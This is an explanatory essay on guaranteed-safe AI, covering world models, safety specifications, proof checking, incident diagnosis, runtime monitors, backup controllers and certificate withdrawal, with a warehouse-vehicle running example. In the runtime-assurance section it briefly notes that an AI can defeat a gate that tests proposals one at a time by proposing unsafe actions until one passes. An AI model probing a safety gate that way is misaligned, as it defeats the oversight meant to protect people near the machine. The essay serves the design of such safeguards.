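# Revising Specifications and World Models After a Guaranteed-Safe AI Deployment Fails

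## What a safety guarantee covers and what it assumes

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers produce a mathematical guarantee about a system's behaviour before deploying it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family and set out its parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers can miss a serious fault.

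A safety guarantee is relative to a description of how the world behaves and a statement of what counts as safe. Either can be wrong, and people may discover the mistake only once the system is running. They then have to find the faulty part, bring the system to a safe state and withdraw its permission to operate. They also have to work out what else relied on the same mistake and how much of the old proof they can keep. There is no established procedure for this with AI systems. The closest experience comes from verified software (programs with machine-checked proofs), control systems with proofs of their own and the regulation of certified products, but it only partly applies.

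### World model, safety specification and verifier

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's surroundings can behave and respond to its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it as a function that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. One distribution is enough when the modeller can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The set is needed for cases where no probabilities are defensible (Knightian uncertainty), in which the modeller lists several possibilities and requires safety under each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by listing the things a person might do and checking them all, because it may not be possible to build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable by people.

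The same paper grades world models from 0 to 5 by how far they should be trusted. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model with a proof that it soundly abstracts the laws of physics is at level 4. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys the predictive models that AI systems use for planning and control, and argues that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer that a model is safe. An error about the current state, or about how the state changes, can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates.

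The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of getting through a shift without a collision, to each pair of a world model and a policy. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick actions based on what it has seen and done. The scheme needs a world model because the specification concerns outcomes. Examining a program is enough to check a rule about its outputs, but checking that nobody gets hurt also requires an account of what those outputs do to people.

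Engineers routinely write specifications for robots and drones. It would be much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about borderline cases of harm and the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world. Engineers could specify a measurable proxy for harm instead, but by Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

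The verifier is a procedure for checking a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or for computing a bound on the probability that it fails to. A proof is a checkable argument that covers every behaviour the world model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with various forms of testing at the lower levels, and count only the top three levels as giving strong guarantees. At level 9, for instance, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. People can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so they can rely on a proof that is far too long to read. A system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permissible range. Setting that range means deciding how much risk a society accepts, which Dalrymple and colleagues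 would ideally leave to collective deliberation.

### A vehicle that has to stop in time

Suppose a driverless vehicle crosses a warehouse at 10 m/s. The specification is that it never runs into a stationary obstacle in its path. Its engineers assume that the brakes engage 0.2 s after the controller signals them and then slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² or more. An assumption here is a statement about the world, the hardware or the users that the proof takes as given.

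During the delay, the vehicle travels 10 × 0.2 = 2 m. Braking to a stop from speed v at deceleration b takes another v²/(2b) = 100/10 = 10 m, so the vehicle needs 12 m in total. Its controller keeps a gap of 14 m, and the vehicle has permission to operate because of a proof that this gap is enough. The spare 2 m is the margin, the amount by which a proven condition exceeds what safety strictly requires.

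Because the braking figure is a minimum, the world model allows any braking at least that strong. The brakes might give 5.1 m/s² on one stop and 7 m/s² on the next. The proof can cover every case by checking the weakest braking allowed, since stronger braking only shortens the stop. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that world models in general, where feasible, allow more behaviours than can really happen, so that what does happen is among them.

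### When a premise turns out to be false

The guarantee is that the system will meet the specification as long as the world behaves in a way the world model allows. In this case, the vehicle will stop before reaching the obstacle if its brakes engage within 0.2 s and decelerate it at 5 m/s² or more.

Now suppose that someone spills oil on the floor and the vehicle can no longer brake at 5 m/s². The proof is still valid, and a checker that accepted it yesterday will accept it today, because a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² does stop in 12 m. But the premise is now false, so the proof does not show whether this vehicle will stop in time. The engineers have lost their reason to believe that it is safe, though this alone does not show that it is dangerous.

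A wrong specification leads to a different kind of failure. Suppose the floor is dry, the brakes perform as the model allows, and the vehicle stops with room to spare, but a crate slides off the front and injures someone. The specification covered collisions but not the load. The proof holds for the actual vehicle, but the property it proves does not rule out this injury. Measuring the brakes would not reveal the fault, because every reading would agree with the model.

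The proof also relies on a trusted base of components that it does not prove correct, including the checker, compiler, runtime and hardware. In the vehicle, this base includes the electronics that turn a decision to brake into a signal at the wheel. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the underlying hardware. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, lists similar risks for software with machine-checked proofs: the specification may be incomplete, the threat model (the account of what an attacker can do) may omit real attack paths, and the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in deployment. ARIA's remedy is to fund a separate team to attack every system that the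 proof-writing teams produce.

A safety guarantee depends on a world model that could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This seems right. Even a million test miles without an intervention support a low failure rate only under certain assumptions, such as that other drivers won't become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. Making these beliefs explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true, but it gives investigators a list of premises to check after an accident.

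They also reply, less convincingly, that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. That may be right, but the system needs to predict only what affects its own plan, while a safety proof requires a model that covers everything relevant that could happen, in a form people can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the proof itself a "proof certificate". The word "certificate" is more useful in its product-regulation sense, as the issued document or token that authorises a deployment on the strength of a proof. The distinction matters after a failure because an issuer can withdraw a certificate but nobody can revoke a theorem. The decision to issue a certificate also includes two judgements that the proof does not contain: that this machine is the one the proof describes, and that this site is one the world model covers.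 *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis of ARIA's research programme of that name, treats the first judgement as an open problem. A regulator who did not carry out the verification needs good reason to think that the proof belongs to the system under review.

### Putting a number on doubt about the model

Engineers who can quantify their uncertainty about a world model can include it in the safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose someone has proved a policy safe for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

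If the model has been right at every earlier step, it is right at the next one with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities multiply, so the model is right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Whenever it is, the proof applies and the system is safe. This is a lower bound on the probability of safety, since some errors in a model do no harm.

If the chance of failure at each step is at most ε, and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 0.999 over 1,000 steps and about 0.37 over 1,000,000. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and 1,000,000 in about 28 hours. To guarantee 0.999 over the million steps, its engineers would need ε to be about one in a billion.

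The multiplication works only if ε is the chance of an error at a step when none has occurred before it. If the engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, and not how errors cluster, they can safely claim no more than 1 − nε, which is zero at a million steps.

The formula also suits events that might happen on any day, such as an oil spill on the floor, better than a misjudged constant, which is either wrong from the start or not wrong at all. If there is a 1% chance that the brakes never gave 5 m/s², and nothing else can go wrong, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 99% however long it runs. Entering that 1% as ε gives 0.37 after only a hundred steps. For both kinds of error, the probability estimate comes from outside the proof, so investigators who trace a failure to the model also have reason to doubt the old value of ε.

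The floor drops as n grows, which is a reason to keep deployments short. Dalrymple and colleagues propose authorising a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. They also propose runtime monitoring for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a backup controller that can take over.

### How far the scheme has got

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build the whole arrangement and put it into use. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system meant to ensure that another AI agent acts only within agreed specifications. Teams of people would audit the world models, which were to serve as the root of trust for certification. One stated aim was to have an organisation maintain a production deployment. Nine research teams took up the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's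 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The plan has since changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team for dedicated machine-learning research because the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he needed would soon arrive without ARIA's funding. Ammann, who succeeded him as programme director, writes in version 2.0 of the thesis that the £18 million meant for that work has moved to open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce models, specifications and proofs at scale. She also judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

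ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that by late 2026 the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The agency had dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical systems such as power grids, but the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end.

This shift affects what the programme can teach us about wrong world models. ARIA argues that the attack surface of pure software is bounded and can in principle be fully described, excluding trickery of users, misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels. If that is right, the new projects should test specifications and trusted bases hard, but they will probably teach us much less about models of warehouses, roads or people.

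Producing proofs may become the easy part of a safety guarantee. By ARIA's figures, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, and ARIA is betting that AI will sharply reduce this effort. Ammann expects that, as proof search scales up, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A proof that a system meets its specification cannot reveal mistakes in the specification or in those assumptions.

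ARIA names no AI system that has been deployed under the full scheme of a world model, a safety specification, a verified proof and a certificate that depends on them. A brief search beyond ARIA's own pages found none either, though it could have missed one. Of the projects ARIA describes, one on pharmaceutical supply chains comes closest. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and begun working with industrial partners to build and test tools.

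## Finding which part of the guarantee was wrong

After an incident, investigators usually have a recording of the sensor readings and commands that led up to it. They can check each step of this recording against the world model to see whether the model allows what happened next, given the command the system had just sent. They can then check the same recording against the safety specification. The two results together usually indicate which part was faulty.

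Investigators should first check that people were using the system within its stated conditions, such as the site, the maximum load and the top speed. If they weren't, the proof didn't apply to what happened, so neither replay can be evidence against it.

| Used within its stated conditions? | Does the world model allow the recording? | Does the recording satisfy the specification? | Where the fault lies |
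|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not yet relevant | Not yet relevant | The way people used the system, or conditions they could not realistically keep |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | The world model |
| Yes | Yes | No | The trusted base, or deployed software that differs from the verified software |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, but someone came to harm | The safety specification |

The third row follows because the proof covers the verified controller in any world the model allows. If the world behaved as the model allows and the system still broke the specification, either the system was not running the verified controller or part of the trusted base was faulty.

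### Three recordings from the warehouse

In the warehouse example, the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with a permitted load on a permitted floor. Its verified controller signals the brakes when an obstacle is 14 m ahead.

In one recording, the controller signals at 14 m and the brakes engage 0.2 s later, with 12 m left, but they slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s². It hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 12) = 2 m/s. The world model allows no braking weaker than 5 m/s², so it was wrong. The collision also broke the specification, but investigators learn nothing more about the proof from that. If the brakes had slowed the vehicle at 4.5 m/s², it would have stopped about 0.9 m short and perhaps nobody would have noticed. A replay would still have exposed the error, which is a good reason to replay some uneventful runs too.

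In another recording, the controller signals for braking when the obstacle is only 11 m away. The brakes engage after 0.2 s and slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², as the model allows, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. The surroundings behaved as the model allows, but the vehicle still broke the specification. Perhaps someone installed an old version of the controller, the compiler changed what it does, or the checker accepted a faulty proof. Investigators can compare the installed program with the verified one, then run the proof through a different checker.

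In the last recording, the controller signals at 14 m, the brakes slow the vehicle at 6 m/s², and it stops 3.7 m short of the obstacle. But the crate slides off and injures someone, as in the earlier example. The recording passes both checks, so the fault is in the specification.

A single incident can involve several faults. If the crate had slid off during the stop with weak brakes, both the world model and the specification would need correcting. Investigators should therefore finish both checks, even if they find an error in the first.

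The rows also aren't sharply separated. Suppose the weak braking came from spilled oil. If the certificate requires a dry floor, the incident belongs in the first row, and the operator has to keep the floor dry. If it doesn't, the incident belongs in the second, and the engineers have to allow for weaker braking. If the operator had no practical way to detect spills, I'd put the incident in the second row in either case, because requiring a dry floor would then amount to predicting that the floor will stay dry.

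Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives a software example of the same ambiguity. People proved binary search correct assuming integers of unlimited size, but in many programming languages integers overflow when a sum gets too large. You could say they proved the wrong property, or that they made a false assumption about integers. The newsletter also points out that people add some assumptions only to make a proof easier, so a program may still work when one of them fails.

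### When one bad event proves nothing

The table treats a world model as a list of what can and cannot happen. Many world models assign probabilities instead, and a bad event may be one that would happen occasionally even if the model were correct.

Suppose that, under the model, each stop independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of weak braking, and a fleet makes 200,000 stops. The engineers should expect about two weak stops, with an 86% chance of at least one, so one weak stop is no reason to change the model. Ten would be a strong reason, because under the model the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000.

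To make this comparison, investigators have to count all the stops, including the uneventful ones. They mostly open recordings of runs that went badly, and rare events will look common in those recordings whether or not the model is right.

A single rare event can still be strong evidence against the model if it comes early. Suppose the model predicts weak braking in 1 in a million stops, and it happens within the first 1,000. Under the model, the chance of that is about 0.1%. Suppose the engineers had also thought there was a 2% chance that the brake pads were defective and would fail once in 1,000 stops on average, which makes a failure that early 63% likely. If these are the only two possibilities, the engineers should now be about 93% confident that the pads are defective. The event is possible under the model, so it doesn't strictly refute the model, but they would be unwise to keep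 relying on it.

If the world model gives several probability distributions, the fair comparison is with the highest rate of weak braking that any of them gives. Similarly, one collision does not violate a specification that requires a 99.9% chance of completing a shift without a collision.

### Gaps and errors in the recording

Missing data can leave two diagnoses possible. Suppose the log of the late braking is missing the time of the brake signal. The wheel speeds show that the brakes took hold 9 m from the obstacle. The controller may have signalled late, at 11 m, and the brakes may have taken their usual 0.2 s, which would be a software fault. Or the controller may have signalled correctly at 14 m and the brakes may have taken 0.5 s, which would be a model error. The rest of the log fits both. Without other evidence, investigators should leave the diagnosis open and treat both the software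 and the model as suspect.

A faulty sensor can mislead investigators further, because the log may repeat its error. Suppose the range sensor read 14 m when the obstacle was 11 m away. The log would show the controller signalling at the correct distance and the brakes working as assumed, but with the obstacle still 3 m away at impact. The error is in the model's assumption about the sensor, but an investigator who relied on the log alone would see both checks pass and blame the specification. Finding the error takes a separate measurement, such as footage from a warehouse camera.

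### Deriving a monitor from the verified model

A model monitor compares the system's behavior with the world model while the system is running, so engineers can find a mismatch without waiting for an accident. But a monitor written by hand may omit part of the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive a monitor by proof from the already verified model. The method is for computer-controlled physical systems, whose models combine program steps with differential equations.

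Their running example is a water tank whose level, x, must stay between 0 and a maximum, m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller reads the level and sets a flow, f, between −1 (draining) and 1 litre per second. The level then changes at the rate f until the next reading. The verified controller may choose any flow up to (m − x)/ε, because at that rate the tank would take ε seconds to fill, and the controller runs again by then.

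The engineers start with a proof that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and m. The derivation then goes as follows, with x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ standing for the level, the flow and the time since the controller last ran, all at the later of two readings:

1. State the monitoring question in logic. The safety proof has the form [α\*]ψ, meaning that every run of the model α, repeated any number of times, ends in a safe state ψ. The monitor needs ⟨α\*⟩(x = x⁺, f = f⁺, t = t⁺), meaning that at least one run ends in the later readings.
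2. Replace the repeated model with a single pass through it, meaning one decision by the controller and one period of flow. Anything that a single pass can explain, the repeated model can explain too.
3. Work through the pass one command at a time, turning each into arithmetic. The limit on the controller's choice becomes −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε. The solution of the differential equation becomes x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺. The time limit becomes 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, and both levels must be at least 0.
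4. Remove whatever the theorem prover can show is always true. The conditions left over are the monitor.

At runtime, the system puts its readings into these conditions and checks the arithmetic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime. The remaining conditions don't hold for every pair of states, so nobody could prove them in advance, but the system can check them for a particular pair using actual measurements. The theorem prover has already done the slow reasoning. Checking the formula on given numbers takes time proportional to its length, while deciding whether such formulas hold for all numbers can take doubly exponential time.

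If the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of consecutive readings passes the check, then each observed step is one the model can make. Together, these steps form a run of the model, and the safety proof covers every such run. The check therefore has to be repeated at every reading for the proof to keep applying to the real tank.

Mitsch and Platzer derive two main kinds of monitor this way. A model monitor compares successive readings with the whole model, including the physics. A controller monitor checks only whether the verified controller could have made the same choice, which in the tank mainly means checking that the flow is within its limits. It needs no information about what happens next, so it can block a bad command before it reaches the valves. (A further kind, the prediction monitor, checks whether the next control cycle would stay safe if the physics departed from the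 model by a bounded amount.)

A simulation tested both the controller monitor and the model monitor, with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller commanded an unsafe flow, and the controller monitor caught the command before it took effect. From 12 seconds, the simulation included an extra flow of 1/20 that was not in the model. By 14 seconds, the level was 0.1 higher than the commanded flow could explain, and the model monitor raised an alarm. The controller monitor could not have detected this problem, because the controller's commands did not cause it.

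This helps separate two rows of the table. In the warehouse, a controller monitor would have flagged the late brake signal, a software fault, and a model monitor would have flagged the weak brakes. But an alarm from a model monitor can have several causes. Mitsch and Platzer list a wrong control action, unexpected behaviour in the surroundings, sensor uncertainty and use of the system outside its intended environment. They take frequent alarms as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revising.

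Model monitors matter most for finding errors in a world model, but they were harder to produce than controller monitors. In 2016, the researchers' newer tool could automatically derive controller monitors for a cruise control, a speed limiter and a ground robot in under 25 seconds each. It produced a model monitor only for the water tank. An older tool produced one for the speed limiter, but this took many manual steps and yielded a formula with 19,850 operators.

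### Why an alarm may not mean the model is wrong

The derivation guarantees only that when the monitor passes, some run of the model is consistent with the readings. When the monitor fails, the readings may still be consistent with the model, because the monitor's formula is a sufficient condition for consistency and may not cover every case.

Replacing repeated passes with a single one can cause a false alarm. Suppose the simulated tank starts empty. The controller sets a flow of 0.3 for 2 seconds, which raises the level to 0.6, and then a flow of −0.1 for 2 seconds, which lowers it to 0.4. If the logger loses the middle reading, the monitor compares a level of 0 with a level of 0.4. From the latest flow of −0.1 over 2 seconds, it calculates that the level should have changed by −0.2, so it raises an alarm, although two ordinary passes through the model explain the readings exactly.

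Rounding can have the same effect. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors calculate with ranges of numbers, so a rounding error can never turn a failure into a pass, but a reading right at the edge of what the model allows may fail.

This is a sensible tradeoff for safety, since a false alarm usually causes only an unnecessary stop. But it means that an alarm alone doesn't prove a model error. Fulton and Platzer (2019) also define both monitors as sufficient conditions in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, where the system chooses among several models at runtime. They note that ModelPlex can produce either a one-way implication or a full equivalence. If it produced an equivalence and the readings are accurate, an alarm does show that the model cannot explain them. If it produced an implication, investigators have to return to the question in step 1 and try to prove that no run of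 the model fits the recording. That is too slow for a running system but feasible afterwards.

Sensor error complicates both alarms and passes. The tank's formula requires the level to match the calculation exactly, so even the smallest measurement error would trigger an alarm. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors that instead check whether any true state within the sensor's known error could explain the readings.

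A monitor that checks a model's assumptions can miss slow changes. In one example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system tracks another aircraft, which the model assumes is flying at a constant speed of 0.5. The sensor has an error of up to 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by as much as 0.2. When the speed began to drift, a monitor that compared only consecutive readings accepted the drift for two steps and raised an alarm only when a single change exceeded 0.2. A monitor that carried forward its bounds on the true speed could detect the drift earlier.

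For the same reason, investigators should replay a whole incident rather than isolated moments. If the warehouse vehicle's speed sensor is accurate to 0.2 m/s, two readings 0.1 s apart leave the braking rate uncertain by 4 m/s², which is too much to distinguish 4 m/s² from 5 m/s². Over the full 2 s of weak braking, the uncertainty falls to 0.2 m/s², which is small enough to rule out 5 m/s².

All of this relies on Mitsch and Platzer's assumption that the sensors stay within their stated error. Their guarantees do not cover a broken sensor.

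### Where verified software has failed

Before they start, investigators would like to know which faults are most likely. For now, the useful evidence comes from verified software rather than AI systems.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They reviewed the code, tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made file operations fail, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others. They spent more than eight months on this, looking specifically for errors in the protocols that coordinate the servers, and found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

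| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (mostly unverified code that connects the proven code to the network and disk) | 11 | Chapar's servers applied duplicate updates as if they were new |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

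Most of the shim-layer bugs would count as world-model errors in the diagnostic table if we treat the network and disk as the proven code's environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the communication properties it assumes hold. They suggested several remedies, including giving up UDP and adding reordered messages to the model. So a replay can show that the model doesn't match the world, but engineers still have to decide which to change.

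Skilled programmers made wrong assumptions about networks and disks, even though both are man-made and well studied. I expect world-model errors to be at least as common for a vehicle working among people and forklifts, although a study of software can't confirm that.

The IronFleet specification bug would not have shown up in any replay, because the deployed code did filter out duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues exposed it by changing seven lines to disable the filter and finding that the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single server, and they did not think this included executing each request only once. In response, they added a comment explaining what the specification leaves out.

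The tool bug was a fault in the trusted base. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message of the verifier's output, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the tool would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover included with IronFleet did crash, because its library files were the wrong type.

Verified code can still fail in ways its proof does not cover. Verdi's proof, for example, did not cover memory use. One Verdi server crashed when another fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from the verified code ran out of stack memory.

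The study is small, and Fonseca and colleagues left out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their results can't show how often those parts fail. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, but found 12 in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems do much more and have many more users, but the difference in protocol bugs suggests that the proofs prevented the kind of error they were meant to prevent.

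A 2026 test of newer software, in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, gave a similar result. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in the programming language Lean, which also checks proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

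The blogger asked an AI agent, Claude, to search the code for bugs. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total, and also wrote 48 files itself based on known attacks on zlib.

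It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside that code. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. This part used the file size stated in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. In the diagnostic table, this is a gap in the specification, because nobody had stated, let alone proved, that the program should survive a header with a false size.

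The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes for far more data. Reading in more data than that overwrites other memory.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it may not be due entirely to the proofs. The fuzzing mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's type system already prevents in ordinary programs. The theorem about recovering the original data also doesn't guarantee good compression, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

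The runtime bug also affected more than lean-zip, because it was present in every version of Lean 4 up to the test build of 11 April 2026. A fix was awaiting approval when the blogger wrote about it.

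## Stopping the system safely and withdrawing its certificate

Diagnosing a failure can take weeks, and the failed system and all its copies may still be running during that time. Someone has to put the system into a safe state, and whoever issued its certificate has to withdraw its permission to operate, often before anyone knows exactly what went wrong.

Switching off an AI system can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't be safely disabled while the car is moving. A controller that balances a power grid may have no safe way to shut down. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed-safe system needs a trustworthy backup, suited to its domain, that can bring it to a safe state once the main controller is out of action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system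 be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

### Handing over to a backup controller

Engineers often build this handover on the Simplex architecture. It has a complex main controller that is not fully verified, a simple backup controller that is fully verified, and a verified switch that selects which controller runs the machine.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but could not verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but never add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is sorted. If the check fails, or the fast program misses its deadline,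 the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

The switch can check whether a command would leave a physical machine in a state that the backup can handle. This is easier than checking whether the command is the right one, which may be impossible. The states that the backup can handle make up its safety envelope. Being inside the envelope is an invariant of the backup, meaning that every step the backup takes keeps the machine inside, so a machine that is inside at the handover stays inside.

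Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's envelope.

The same arrangement suits a main controller that is a learned AI system. The 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends using it alongside testing and proof, because open environments will always produce some behaviour that nobody anticipated.

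Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, work out when the safety guarantee does not depend on the AI at all. In their setup, a gate issues a set of approved actions at each step, and the backup takes over if the AI proposes anything else. The probability of a safety violation is then at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

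where α_t bounds the chance that the approved set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η bounds the chance that the guarantee behind the backup fails. Neither depends on the AI, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the safety argument, as long as it has no other route to the motors and brakes.

The gate has to approve a whole set of actions at once. Many designs test each proposal separately, and an AI can defeat them by proposing unsafe actions until one passes. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 40% for ten unsafe proposals and 92% for 50.

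This result also shows that replacing the AI after an accident does not change the bound. If the bound was wrong because the gate and the backup relied on a false world model, it is still wrong with the new AI.

### A backup that does not share the mistake

Sha and his colleagues designed Simplex to cope with faulty control software, not a wrong world model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that engineers compute the safety envelope from a given model of the physics. If damage changes the physics, the envelope may no longer be valid. The switch can have the same weakness. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a version in which a safety monitor uses a nominal model to predict the system's next state. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores using runtime checks instead of verifying the backup in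 advance, but checking where a command will lead still requires a model.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a backup controller that only brakes, and its engineers proved it safe by assuming, as they did for the main controller, that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² or more. On an oily floor that allows only 4 m/s², even if the handover works perfectly, the vehicle will still hit the obstacle, as it did in the first warehouse recording, because both proofs relied on the same false assumption.

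Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle avoids this by giving the backup its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The backup also has a smaller specification, which only requires it to maintain a core of safety outside the stated scenarios where the main system has to drive safely and usefully. There can be several levels of backup, and model monitors trigger the switch to a backup, ideally before the danger arrives.

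A weaker assumption holds whenever the original does, and in other cases too. The engineers might prove the warehouse backup safe for any braking of 2 m/s² or more. From 10 m/s, the vehicle would then need 2 + 100/4 = 27 m to stop. With a 14 m gap, the backup can guarantee a stop only from about 7.1 m/s or less. The vehicle has to be inside the backup's envelope at handover, so its main controller must either keep a 27 m gap or slow down by nearly a third. This slows the warehouse every day, even when the brakes are fine, which will tempt operators to accept a backup with stronger assumptions than they should.

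A less restrictive plan is to keep driving at 10 m/s and drop to 3 m/s at the first sign of weak braking. At 3 m/s, the backup needs only 2.85 m to stop the vehicle. This plan protects the vehicle's later stops, and the rest of the fleet if the other vehicles are alerted, but it doesn't protect the first stop on the oil.

A better gate could not fix this. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any gate that cannot fully observe the state of the world. For example, if dry and oily floors look identical to the vehicle until it brakes, a gate that allows full speed on at least 90% of approaches over a dry floor will also allow it on at least 90% of approaches over an oily one. The engineers have to find a way to tell the floors apart, such as lightly testing the brakes as the vehicle enters each aisle, or accept the lower speed.

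Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex for changes in the physics. It adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model, and it switches to the backup when the estimate passes a threshold or the machine is about to leave the envelope. They prove that the backup keeps the machine within a fixed error of an ideal model, even after several successive failures. In one of their examples, wheel damage increases the friction on a cart balancing a pendulum.

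This proof itself assumes that the disturbance stays within limits the engineers know in advance, that failures do not follow each other too quickly, and that the sensors and actuators do not fail. Extra friction in the cart's wheels fits these conditions, but worn brake pads violate the last one because a brake is an actuator.

Before relying on a backup after an incident, engineers should also check the recording against the backup's world model. If the failed system's model assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² and the backup's assumes at least 2 m/s², a recording of braking at 4 m/s² refutes only the first assumption. A recording of 1.5 m/s² would refute both, and people would have to clear the floor before the vehicles moved again.

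Even with a better proof, the backup uses the same brakes on the same floor as the main controller, and perhaps the same range sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating a component gives little protection against a design fault, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the number of shared failures. *GURU* (2026) reports similar experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault present in every identical copy and the established defence is to use versions with different designs.

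### Suspension and revocation

A handover makes one machine safe for the time being. If 10,000 vehicles run on the same world model, the other 9,999 still have a certificate that depends on a false premise. (Other products may depend on it too, and finding them is a separate job.)

The issuer can suspend the certificate temporarily or revoke it permanently. It can restore a suspended certificate if the doubt that prompted the suspension turns out to be unfounded, but after a revocation the operator needs a new certificate.

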